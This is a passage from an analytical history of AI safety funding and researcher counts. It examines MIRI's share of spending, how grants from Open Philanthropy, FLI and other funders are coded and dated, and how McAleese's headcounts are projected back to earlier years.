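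MIRI, CHAI and Ought were the three technical groups with regular budget figures. Together they spent $5.7 million in 2018, of which MIRI spent 66 per cent. MIRI's share rose to 67 per cent in 2019, 72 per cent in 2020 and 74 per cent in 2021. On these budgets alone, MIRI, the organisation best known for agent foundations, became more dominant in the years when the field is supposed to have turned to experiments.

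The result depends mainly on which organisations disclosed a budget. The reviews were for donors, and charities that wanted donations had a reason to share their accounts. OpenAI and DeepMind did not need small donors, and the reviewer gave no figures for their safety teams. The 2021 reviews also gave no budgets for Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center or Redwood Research, a new Berkeley non-profit that ran experiments on language models. All three were well funded or not asking for money. The missing organisations focused much more on machine learning than the ones in the table, so calculations from public budgets overstate the share of agent foundations, and this bias increases as the companies grow.

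The figures for strategy also have gaps. FHI asked to be left out of the 2017 review and didn't answer questions about donations in the next two years. In 2021 Oxford University had temporarily stopped it from raising funds, and it could not share financial information, so the table can't show how the split between MIRI and FHI that Farquhar found in 2014 changed after that.

Mixing planned with actual spending would cause another error. Each review gave organisations' planned spending for the coming year, and the next review usually gave what they had spent. For 2020, MIRI planned to spend $6.8 million and spent about $7.5 million, CHAI planned $2.15 million and spent $1.65 million, and Ought planned $2.5 million and spent $1.2 million. MIRI therefore accounted for 59 per cent of the three groups' planned spending but 72 per cent of their actual spending. The table uses actual spending wherever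 there is a later figure. Estimates made before the year is over can also be wrong. In December 2017 the reviewer put MIRI's spending for that year at $1.9 million, about 10 per cent too low.

### Why MIRI's budget grew

MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, but partly through luck, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that donors were becoming more convinced of the case for theory. *Timeline of AI safety* records that cryptocurrency prices did very well in 2017 and that several people who had grown rich from them gave to MIRI. A charity can spend such gifts over several years, so MIRI's budget in 2019 may partly reflect cryptocurrency prices in 2017. By late 2021 MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, again largely because of cryptocurrency, although its spending had barely changed since the year before. A series based on income would therefore show a surge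 that a series based on spending would not.

Research also didn't grow in proportion to spending. In its December 2019 fundraiser, MIRI (2019) credited donors with helping it double its research team in two years. Its yearly spending almost tripled between 2017 and 2019, so spending per researcher rose by roughly 40 per cent. Using dollars to measure the amount of work would overstate MIRI's growth by about that much.

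Agent foundations did not receive all of the growth either. MIRI accounted for 72 per cent of what MIRI, CHAI and Ought spent together in 2020. If its new research directions took between 30 and 70 per cent of its spending, the remainder was between 22 and 51 per cent of the three organisations' total. That range is an upper limit on spending on agent foundations at MIRI, since the remainder also paid for offices and administration.

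The missing industry budgets matter more than any of these corrections. MIRI had 38 per cent of technical spending in 2016, and its $7.5 million in 2020 would be the same share if the total were about $20 million. MIRI, CHAI and Ought spent about $10.4 million, which would leave $9.6 million for the companies and everyone else. That would pay for 32 researchers at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year each, or 16 at $600,000. If the companies and everyone else employed more researchers than that, MIRI's share of technical spending fell between 2016 and 2020, even though its budget grew faster than at any earlier time in the decade.

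## Coding grants by recipient and purpose

Grant records cover some organisations that never published a budget. Redwood Research, for example, gave no spending figures to the donor who reviewed the field's charities, but its largest funder announced its grants to Redwood.

To turn a list of grants into a share, an analyst chooses which funders to include and removes money that appears twice because one funder passed it to another. The analyst also has to decide how much of each grant paid for agent foundations and which year the money belongs to. If g is the size of a grant, a is the fraction that paid for agent foundations, and p is the fraction that belongs to the year in question, the share for that year is

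s = Σ(g × p × a) / Σ(g × p)

where Σ means adding up over all the grants. An analyst who codes by recipient sets a to 1 for every grant to MIRI and to 0 for everyone else. Coding by purpose means finding out what each grant was for and allowing fractions. Dating by award puts the whole grant in the year the funder made it, while dating by spending spreads it over the years it was meant to last.

Coding by recipient and coding by purpose can give different results even for a simple grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) said would pay for work on both its agent foundations and machine learning agendas. Coding by recipient classifies all $500,000 as agent foundations, while coding by purpose classifies only about $250,000 that way, since MIRI then put roughly half its effort into each agenda.

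Coding by recipient also fails when MIRI merely handled the money. AI Impacts works on strategic questions, but Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 through MIRI. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* records $82,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, again with MIRI as the receiving charity. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to programmers who wanted to move into safety work. These grants total only $332,000, but anyone coding from a database that lists only the receiving charity would count all of it as agent foundations.

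Several public databases combine funders' grant lists. Historians of the field have used Vipul Naik's Donations List Website most. It records grants by donor, recipient, cause and date. *Announcing Trace* introduced a newer database in 2026 that tracks $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003. It includes labeled rough estimates where nobody has reported a sum. These databases greatly reduce the searching, but their users still have to choose a and p for every grant.

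### One grant to MIRI

These choices can change a single year's figure by more than $1 million, as with Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750 in general support, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the grant at $6,243,750. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy had planned to raise the other $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but later dropped the partnership. Other funders supplied the money, so MIRI still got the full amount.

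The grant covered two years. Its contribution to the 2020 total, in millions of dollars, could therefore be any of the following:

| | Open Philanthropy's amount | Good Ventures' amount |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in 2020 | 7.70 | 6.24 |
| Half in 2020, half in 2021 | 3.85 | 3.12 |

None of these figures accounts for how MIRI used the money. If its new research directions took between 30 and 70 per cent of its work that year, agent foundations received between $1.2 million and $2.7 million of the $3.85 million. The lowest combination of choices gives $0.9 million for agent foundations in 2020, and the highest gives $7.7 million, more than eight times as much.

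For measuring research, $3.85 million is the best starting point, because MIRI received the full grant and meant it to last two years.

In its announcement, MIRI put Open Philanthropy's support at an average of $4.38 million a year, which includes about $1.06 million that was still to come from a grant made in 2019. Entering both $4.38 million for 2020 and the full 2019 grant therefore counts the $1.06 million twice.

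### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

FLI's first round came to about $7 million for 37 projects. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million that year, and Open Philanthropy added $1.19 million towards the round. Adding all three sums would overstate research grants at $18.2 million, because only the $7 million went to researchers.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, leaves some overlaps of this kind in its tables because they hardly affect the overall picture. That is sensible for the much larger field of the 2020s, but in 2015 a single regranter handled most of the grant money, and leaving in the overlap would have more than doubled the total.

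The projects were varied, as these examples show:

| Recipient | Topic | By subject | By method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | Agent foundations | Theory |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Formal verification of reflective reasoning | Agent foundations | Theory |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment and reasoning about moral choices | Machine learning, or agent foundations in the broad sense | Mostly theory |
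| Alex Aiken, Stanford | Verifying machine learning systems | Machine learning | Both |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when a learned system will fail | Machine learning | Both |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring people's values from their behaviour | Machine learning | Both |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A centre for research on AI strategy | Macrostrategy | Neither |

Coding by recipient would misclassify Kumar's project. He worked at a university, so the grant looks like academic computer science, but its subject, how a system can reason reliably about a system like itself, came directly from MIRI's agenda. Kumar wrote a paper on it with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein, and MIRI chose that paper as one of five that Open Philanthropy should use to judge MIRI's research.

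Agent foundations received only a small part of FLI's $7 million grant round in 2015. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, FLI has given MIRI $412,252 in total. Even if all of that had come in 2015, it would have been 6 per cent of the round. Excluding the $1.5 million that went to Bostrom's centre raises MIRI's maximum share to 7.5 per cent. Kumar's grant was small and barely changes either figure.

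The share of theory is much harder to estimate. A proposal to detect failures in learned systems can lead to a theorem, an experiment or both, and an abstract written before the work starts is a poor guide to the outcome. If each project coded "both" counts as half theory, the result depends mainly on that arbitrary weight. FLI's round is therefore good evidence that agent foundations was a minority interest among the academics it funded, but weak evidence of how many of them did theory.

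### Open Philanthropy from 2015

Open Philanthropy's AI grants totaled $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, by award date. The 2015 figure is entirely its contribution to FLI's round, so an analyst who has already counted FLI's awards can avoid double counting by entering zero for Open Philanthropy that year.

The 2016 figure of $6.56 million matches Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending that year only by coincidence. The grants database lists Open Philanthropy grants of $5,556,000 to CHAI, $500,000 to MIRI, $277,000 to George Mason University for research on future AI scenarios, $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and $32,000 to AI Impacts, which add up to $6,564,000.

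The two totals measure different things, since Farquhar counted spending during 2016 and most of CHAI's grant paid for work in later years. Dividing one by the other would wrongly imply that Open Philanthropy paid for all AI safety work in 2016, when it had provided less than a third of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy filed its general support for FLI, $726,000 between 2016 and 2020, under global catastrophic risks, so a search of its AI category alone leaves this money out. The omission is convenient here because FLI passes much of its money on.

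The next table compares Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI with those to three other technical groups, in millions of dollars. The CHAI row shows only its two largest grants.

| Recipient | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, by award | 0.50 | 3.75 | 0.15 | 2.65 | 7.70 | – | – |
| MIRI, spread over each grant's term | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.84 | 4.91 | 3.85 | – |
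| OpenAI | – | 30.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| CHAI | 5.56 | – | – | – | – | 11 | – |
| Redwood Research | – | – | – | – | – | 9.4 | 10.7 |

The two rows for MIRI both total $14.75 million but divide it differently by year. Spread over the terms of the grants, support rose every year until 2020. Counting by award date makes it look as if Open Philanthropy backed MIRI in 2017, nearly dropped it in 2018, returned in 2019 and stopped in 2021. This is misleading because the 2017 grant was for three years, at $1.25 million a year according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), and was still paying for research in 2018 and 2019.

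Grant amounts can also change after the award. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019, but according to a note, that total includes money the funder added in November. MIRI expected about $1.06 million for the second year, which suggests that the original grant was about $2.1 million. Someone who copied the database in the summer of 2019 would have a figure about half a million dollars too low.

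MIRI spent about $28.6 million from 2016 to 2021, so Open Philanthropy's $14.75 million in grants would have covered 52 per cent of it. That fits Open Philanthropy's 2017 statement that it aimed to support about half of MIRI's budget. A list of Open Philanthropy's grants therefore captures only about half of MIRI's spending.

The change in 2021 is real, but counting grants by award date exaggerates it. Open Philanthropy awarded grants to CHAI and Redwood that year but none to MIRI, which still had $3.85 million from the second half of its 2020 grant. CHAI's $11 million was for five years, or $2.2 million a year. If Redwood spent all of its $9.4 million in 2021, MIRI had 25 per cent of the three groups' Open Philanthropy money for that year. Redwood was new and probably spent less, which would make MIRI's share higher.

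By 2022 Open Philanthropy's grants had clearly shifted toward empirical work. MIRI had no new general support from the funder, while Redwood received $10.7 million for a programme of experiments on language models. Open Philanthropy had also started funding several university groups to study inputs designed to fool neural networks. Judging by these grants alone, the shift probably happened between February 2020, when Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, and the end of 2021.

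### OpenAI and the total for 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, several times more than it had given to any other AI group. The grant dominates the year's total:

| Recipient | Millions of dollars | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.00 | General support for an AI developer |
| MIRI | 3.75 | Agent foundations and new research directions |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2.40 | Machine learning |
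| FHI | 2.00 | Macrostrategy |
| UCLA School of Law | 1.54 | Policy |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | 1.45 | Machine learning |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | 1.34 | Machine learning |
| CHAI, through another charity | 0.40 | Machine learning |
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | 0.30 | Policy and macrostrategy |
| A prize for clear explanations of machine learning | 0.03 | Machine learning |
| Total | 43.2 | |

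The exact sum for FHI was $1,995,425, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

MIRI received 9 per cent of the $43.2 million. Excluding the single OpenAI grant reduces the total to $13.2 million and roughly triples MIRI's share, to 28 per cent. Excluding policy and macrostrategy as well reduces the total to about $9.4 million and raises MIRI's share to 40 per cent, more than four times the original figure.

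Over three years, OpenAI received $10 million a year and MIRI received $1.25 million a year, so OpenAI's total is eight times MIRI's whether or not the grants are spread over time.

How to code the $30 million depends on how much of it paid for safety research. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) described the money as general support and noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership between the two organisations. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with another member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

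Arguably, more of the OpenAI grant should be counted as safety funding. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Karnofsky planned to encourage such research from the board. If he succeeded, the grant could have produced more safety work than it paid for directly. But that would be an effect of the board seat, and its size can't be measured from a grants database.

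Critics at the time also doubted that the grant had paid for a research programme. In 2017, a commenter on the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* argued that a good $30 million safety programme inside OpenAI would be a pleasant surprise, but would make Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant a gross misrepresentation. The commenter is right about what that explanation implies, since Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the influence it would bring and did not list any safety projects that it would fund.

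The size of OpenAI's safety team allows a rough estimate. AI Impacts put it at fewer than three or four people at the end of 2016. Three researchers for three years, at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 a year each, would cost $2.7 million, or 9 per cent of the grant. The team grew, and an average of ten people over the same period would cost $9 million, or 30 per cent. Both figures would be lower if OpenAI's other large donors paid for part of the team.

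| Safety research as a share of the OpenAI grant | Open Philanthropy's total for 2017, in millions of dollars | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 13.2 | 28 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 15.9 | 24 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 22.2 | 17 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 43.2 | 9 per cent |

A figure between 17 and 28 per cent is much easier to defend than 9 per cent, because most of the $30 million did not fund safety research in any ordinary sense. The jump from $6.56 million to $43.2 million came mostly from one grant intended to influence a company. Open Philanthropy also increased its support for MIRI that year, more than sevenfold by total award or two and a half times by funding per year, so the jump was not a sudden turn from theory to experiments.

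### The smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund began making grants in 2017. It collects donations from the public and from larger funders, and typically makes small grants, many of them to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research. In July 2018, before it adopted that approach, it gave MIRI about $489,000, or 53 per cent of a $917,000 round.

That share soon fell as the fund spread its money over many people. MIRI received another $100,000 in April 2020 and has received $789,000 from the fund in total. Small grants to individuals are the hardest to code. When a recipient has no employer or publications, the analyst has only a line or two about the project. Someone paid to study mathematics for six months might go on to work on agent foundations, run experiments or leave the field.

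The Survival and Flourishing Fund started making grants in 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It usually runs two rounds a year and funds both new and established organisations. Tallinn also donates directly, so a search for the fund alone misses part of his giving. MIRI's list shows $3.37 million from the fund and another $1.63 million from Tallinn.

The totals for these funders come from Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), a survey of grant databases that he has since updated. Combining his figures with MIRI's list of contributors gives MIRI's share of each funder's AI safety money:

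| Funder | To MIRI, in millions of dollars | To AI safety, in millions of dollars | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 15.9 | 336 | 5 per cent |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 3.4 | 53 | 6 per cent |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 0.8 | 10 | 8 per cent |
| FLI's 2015 round | at most 0.4 | 7 | at most 6 per cent |

The shares may be slightly too high because MIRI last updated its list in April 2026, while the funders' totals mostly run to the end of 2023. MIRI's figure for Open Philanthropy is also about $1.2 million more than its grants for MIRI's own work between 2016 and 2022. The difference may include later grants and money for AI Impacts that passed through MIRI's accounts.

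Four funders with different donors and procedures gave MIRI strikingly similar shares of their AI safety money, about 5 to 8 per cent each, or a little less in FLI's case. But these shares cover each funder's whole history, and the large sums of 2021 to 2023 weigh heavily in them. In 2017 alone, Open Philanthropy's share was 28 per cent, excluding the OpenAI grant.

The FTX Future Fund existed for nine months of 2022. At its launch, it was associated with plans to give about $160 million to AI safety, but the grants it made by name came to a small fraction of that. McAleese put its AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June and $32 million from February to August. He left out grants after the start of August because recipients might have to return the money in the bankruptcy. He warned that even the earlier figure could be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants.

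Its grants went to very different kinds of work:

- Ought received $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models.
- Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for research on alignment theory.
- A training programme in machine learning safety received $490,000.
- AI Impacts received $250,000 for a survey of experts about when AI would exceed human performance.
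- A computer vision conference received $30,000 for prizes in adversarial robustness, the study of how to make networks resist inputs designed to fool them.

Coding by recipient would also misplace Levine's grant, putting it with academic machine learning when its purpose was theory. The grant was 5 per cent of the $32 million or 7.5 per cent of the $20 million. Redwood received more than four times as much from the fund in July, $6.6 million. The fund therefore paid for some theory, but in 2022 it gave considerably more to experimental and applied work.

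### McAleese's totals and what they leave out

McAleese wrote his survey to show people where they could apply for money, and he did not divide grants between theory and empirical work. The survey is useful here mainly as a total for calculating each category's share of funding. He added up the grants of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, and included a few very large gifts of cryptocurrency. By this count, funding rose by about $13 million a year on average.

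To avoid counting regranted money twice, McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's total. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the fund's money in 2022. The fund has also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but McAleese doesn't mention subtracting that. Any remaining double counting is small relative to the totals, since the Long-Term Future Fund had spent only about $10 million on AI safety.

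His yearly figures for Open Philanthropy jump up and down because he did not spread grants over the years they covered. He gives CHAI's five-year grant of 2021 as an example. A reader who took his chart as a record of research would conclude that the field shrank in some years when it was probably growing.

The chart also leaves out most smaller funds, academic grants, ordinary individual donations and all company spending on in-house safety teams. McAleese estimated this company spending separately for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up. He multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This works out at $300,000 to $600,000 per person, up to twice what Farquhar had assumed.

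In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million, a total of $80.3 million. Adding McAleese's estimate of $32 million from the companies reduces any share calculated from the three funds by more than a quarter, so a group with 10 per cent of the grant money would have 7 per cent of the larger total. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low because companies also spend heavily on computing.

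His estimate for academia is very uncertain. He put money from outside the usual safety funders at about $1 million in a normal year, but his model's bounds ran from $220,000 to $64 million. The upper bound is twice his figure for all four companies.

Individual gifts matter most for MIRI. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it $4 million. The two gifts totaled $19.6 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2022. Open Philanthropy made no new grant to MIRI in 2021.

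Open Philanthropy's AI grants of every kind peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. MIRI received none of that money, but adding the two cryptocurrency gifts raises its share of the total from zero to 19 per cent. Neither share is a good measure of research, because MIRI saved most of the gifts. Still, the comparison shows that professional grantmakers and rich individuals were moving in different directions, and a list of foundation grants leaves out the individuals.

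### A dataset of 323 events

A dataset compiled in 2026 covers the field's entire history, from 2005 to mid-2026. It contains 323 events, including publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Of these, 79 entries record itemised grants worth $763.6 million in total. The compiler kept these grants separate from funders' yearly totals, investments in companies and pledges to avoid counting the same money twice.

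Open Philanthropy's itemised grants in the dataset come to $176.8 million and its yearly totals to $304.5 million, so more than 40 per cent of its money has no itemised entry. Adding the two would count the itemised grants twice. MIRI's $14.75 million is 8 per cent of the itemised grants and 5 per cent of the yearly totals.

Some entries are not itemised grants, meaning stated sums to named recipients. The $144 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the sum of its announced totals for 2020 to 2025, which cover all its causes. The totals for 2020 to 2022 come to about $43 million, whereas McAleese's figures imply that the fund gave only about $23 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2022. Government programmes make up another $339 million, or 44 per cent of the whole, and some of these entries are budgets that had not yet been spent.

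Most of this money also came too late to bear on 2012–2022, since only about a quarter of the $763.6 million dates from before 2022. Any recipient's share of the full sum would mostly reflect how governments responded to ChatGPT. The main foundations and regranters on MIRI's list (Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and FLI) have given MIRI $21.6 million over the years, which is 3 per cent of $763.6 million. That percentage is almost useless for judging how donors chose between theory and experiments in, say, 2018.

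The sorting of grants by research topic also has gaps. The dataset has only $1.04 million for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Yet McAleese lists a single $2.6 million grant for interpretability research from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in November 2023. Much other work on the subject took place inside companies or under general support, so a count of grants by topic leaves it out. The dataset also has no separate field for recipients, which makes it hard to recode the grants by organisation and see what changes.

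The compiler describes the yearly totals for Open Philanthropy as investment in technical safety, but the $43.2 million for 2017 includes the whole OpenAI grant and $3.8 million for FHI, UCLA and Yale, whose work was mostly strategy and policy. The totals need relabelling before anyone uses them to measure funding for technical research.

The dataset's best-known result is based on events, not money. Foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. This drop is an imprecise measure of the field's move away from theory, because the first period has only nine events, six of them about foundations and strategy. If the compiler had found three more events about other subjects, the share would have been 50 per cent.

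The category is also too broad to measure agent foundations, because it includes macrostrategy, forecasting and research on learning human values. The early events include the founding of FHI and GCRI, neither of which did much technical work. Some of the fall therefore reflects the decline of institutes that studied the long-term future, rather than a shift from mathematics to experiments.

The later figure depends on how thoroughly each period was searched. The compiler searched recent years in far more detail, using original documents, and relied more on retrospective accounts for the early years. Those accounts mention the founding of an institute but rarely a workshop or a minor paper. Every recorded event up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation, although MIRI and FHI were publishing research throughout. An equally thorough search of those years would probably turn up dozens of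 papers, most of them on foundations and strategy, because so few people were doing anything else. The early share might then be higher than 67 per cent.

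## Counting researchers

Headcounts avoid two of the problems with measuring the field by money. They can include groups that never published a budget, and they give a researcher at OpenAI the same weight as one at MIRI, whatever each costs to employ. To make one, an analyst lists the groups working on AI safety, estimates each group's FTEs from its staff page and research output, assigns each group to one category, and adds up the FTEs in each category. Stephen McAleese, who also surveyed the field's funding, has made two such counts.

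### The count for 2022

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese arrived at about 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. His tables add up to 277 and 86, and he thought the true figures could be higher because he had probably missed some groups. He relied on staff pages where he could, and otherwise asked employees, counted the authors of recent publications or used LinkedIn. The technical researchers were:

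| Group | Estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 |
| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 |
| FHI | 10 | 5–30 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 |
| Fund for Alignment Research | 10 | 5–15 |
| GoodAI | 10 | 5–15 |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 |
| Three professors' groups (Bowman, Steinhardt, Krueger) | 23 | 9–30 |
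| Alignment Research Center | 2 | 2–5 |
| Six smaller groups | 20 | 13–39 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

McAleese got the range for the total by adding the low figures together and the high figures together, which makes sense only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 200 to 375. The right width is probably between the two, since a looser definition of safety research would raise every estimate at once.

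MIRI's ten researchers are 4 per cent of the total, and adding the Alignment Research Center's two barely changes that. The largest row, "Other", consists of 80 people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and belonged to none of the listed groups. Some were students or trainees and some worked independently. McAleese didn't divide them by subject, so agent foundations' share of the field could have been anywhere from 4 per cent, if none of them worked on it, to 32 per cent, if all of them did.

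The upper bound is far-fetched, but if only a quarter of the 80 worked on agent foundations, the field's share would be 11 per cent, nearly three times the figure implied by MIRI's row. McAleese's example of an independent researcher is John Wentworth, who works on theory. He may be typical, because a theorist can work on a small grant, while large experiments need engineers and computing. If so, a count that leaves out people without an employer will miss more theory than empirical work.

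The non-technical figure is less certain. One commenter argued for about 55, because many staff at policy institutes work on other things, and McAleese lowered the figures in several rows in response. MIRI accounts for just under 3 per cent of all 363 technical and non-technical researchers.

### The 2025 update

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs by September 2025. The rows of the technical table add up to 629, or 604 without three groups that had closed. The total printed under the table, 645, is left over from an earlier version that listed one group twice. The non-technical rows add up to 489.

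The table has four entries for agent foundations: MIRI with ten FTEs, Dovetail Research with five, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. It lists MIRI's technical research as having closed in 2024, so the other three account for all eight active researchers in agent foundations, a little over 1 per cent of the 604 across all fields.

McAleese found the groups with Google searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and made what he called an intuitive guess at the size of each. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do safety research without the label. McAleese agreed. The narrower count is still useful as a measure of people who saw themselves as working on safety.

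### Projecting the counts back

Neither count directly measured how many people worked in the field in 2014 or 2017. To graph the field's growth, McAleese estimated each group's past size from its founding date and latest size, using a different rule for each count.

In 2022 he assumed that groups grow in a straight line. If a group started in year f and has N researchers in year t, its size in an earlier year y is

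1 + (N − 1) × (y − f) / (t − f)

This version starts each group with one person, as McAleese later described the rule, although the 2022 post has groups growing from zero. In 2025 he simplified the rule by giving every group its current size from its founding onward. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers in the 2025 table, so the estimate for 2017 is 14.5 under linear growth and 30 under constant size.

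The next table applies both rules to the 2025 list. The linear columns are based on the assumption that MIRI and FHI reached their ten researchers in 2024, the closing year given for both in the list.

| Year | Agent foundations, constant | All technical, constant | Share | Agent foundations, linear | All technical, linear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 56 | 18 per cent | 6.3 | 22 | 28 per cent |
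| 2017 | 12 | 110 | 11 per cent | 8.4 | 43 | 20 per cent |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 8 per cent | 9.9 | 80 | 12 per cent |
| 2022 | 17 | 386 | 4 per cent | 11.9 | 158 | 8 per cent |

Counting the Alignment Research Center as agent foundations adds about one percentage point in 2022. The result also depends on which list of groups is used. McAleese's 2022 projection had fewer groups and put 15 people at MIRI, which he cut to ten in his main table after readers commented. Using the projection's list and assuming linear growth, MIRI's share in 2017 is 27 per cent.

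Under either rule, agent foundations' share of researchers falls by about three-quarters between 2014 and 2022. Much of this fall results from the counting method. Agent foundations consists almost entirely of one old institute whose size hardly changes, so each new group lowers its share, and groups that later became large lower it most. Anthropic enters the constant-size series in 2021 with 40 researchers, although McAleese's own estimate for 2022 was 15.

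That estimate allows a rough test of both rules. McAleese counted 197 technical researchers in 2022, excluding the "Other" row, which the 2025 list doesn't have. Assuming constant group sizes gives 386, nearly twice as many, and assuming linear growth gives 158. The linear rule is clearly closer, though somewhat low, perhaps because many groups hire quickly at first and then level off.

The estimates for the early years are less reliable. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI at the time. McAleese's graph showed about 50, and the rows of his table add up to 56. He agreed that his figure was too high and pointed to DeepMind, whose full 30 safety researchers he had counted in every year from 2010. Replacing those 30 with the three or four DeepMind employed at the end of 2016 lowers the 2015 total to about 30, close to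 the commenter's guess, and raises MIRI's share from 18 per cent to a third.

McAleese's count of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in his earlier graph to more than 100, and nearly all of the increase comes from the change of rule. His new list gives 34 researchers for 2016 under the old rule and 108 under the new one. The increase is therefore not evidence for another commenter's suspicion that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, in which case the 2025 total might also be far too low.

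Founding dates are another weakness. The 2025 list counts nine researchers in Jacob Steinhardt's group and 15 in David Krueger's starting in 2016, when both were still graduate students. Those 24 people are more than a fifth of the constant-size total for that year. In 2022 McAleese called his starting dates for such groups "rough guesses" and thought his model was fairly robust to them. The growth curve may be, but any one group's share in 2016 is not.

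The list also leaves out groups that disappeared before 2025, such as Ought, and includes only three that had closed. Most of the academics whom FLI paid from 2016 are missing too. Their absence makes agent foundations look larger, while the inflated sizes of the surviving groups make it look smaller. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The count applies each group's later category, as well as its later size, to earlier years. For example, it classifies OpenAI's 15 researchers as working on the safety of large language models from 2016, four years before GPT-3. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) describes groups' research as it stood that year, which is a better basis for classifying them.

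The mismatch is even larger if non-technical researchers are counted too. Six of the non-technical entries date from 2014 or earlier. If their size has not changed since then, they employed 49 people in 2014, including ten working on governance at DeepMind. MIRI would then have had about 10 per cent of all safety researchers that year, compared with 54 per cent of all safety spending.

### Staff numbers from the time

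The best figures for any single year before 2022 come from Sebastian Farquhar's survey on the AI Impacts site, because he asked about staff while they held their jobs. For the end of 2016, he counted seven research fellows at MIRI, three or four FTEs at DeepMind, and 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs at OpenAI and Google Brain, a separate AI laboratory at Google. The company figures rest on anecdotal information about hiring.

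MIRI had between half and two-thirds of the researchers at these four groups. It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs each or combined. MIRI's share was 56 to 67 per cent if that figure is combined, but could have been as low as 50 per cent if it applies to each.

The constant-size rule gives MIRI 9 per cent of all technical researchers in 2016. This differs from Farquhar's count partly because the 2025 list covers more groups, but more because of the group sizes used. Under the rule, MIRI has ten people, DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, so MIRI has only 18 per cent of the researchers even at the groups Farquhar counted (the 2025 list has no separate entry for Google Brain).

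Assuming linear growth works surprisingly well for two of the organizations, giving exactly seven researchers at MIRI in 2016 and one at OpenAI. For DeepMind it gives 12.6, more than three times Farquhar's estimate, because DeepMind was a general AI company for years before it had a safety team of any size. A back-projection for a company should start from when its safety team formed.

Farquhar's staff numbers have the opposite bias, because they omit FHI and the academics with FLI grants. He puts university spending on technical safety research in 2016 at $1.22 million, enough for six to 12 FTEs at $100,000 to $200,000 each. FHI did little technical work, so two people is a reasonable guess. Adding these groups gives a technical field of roughly 18 to 28 people, with 25 to 38 per cent of them at MIRI.

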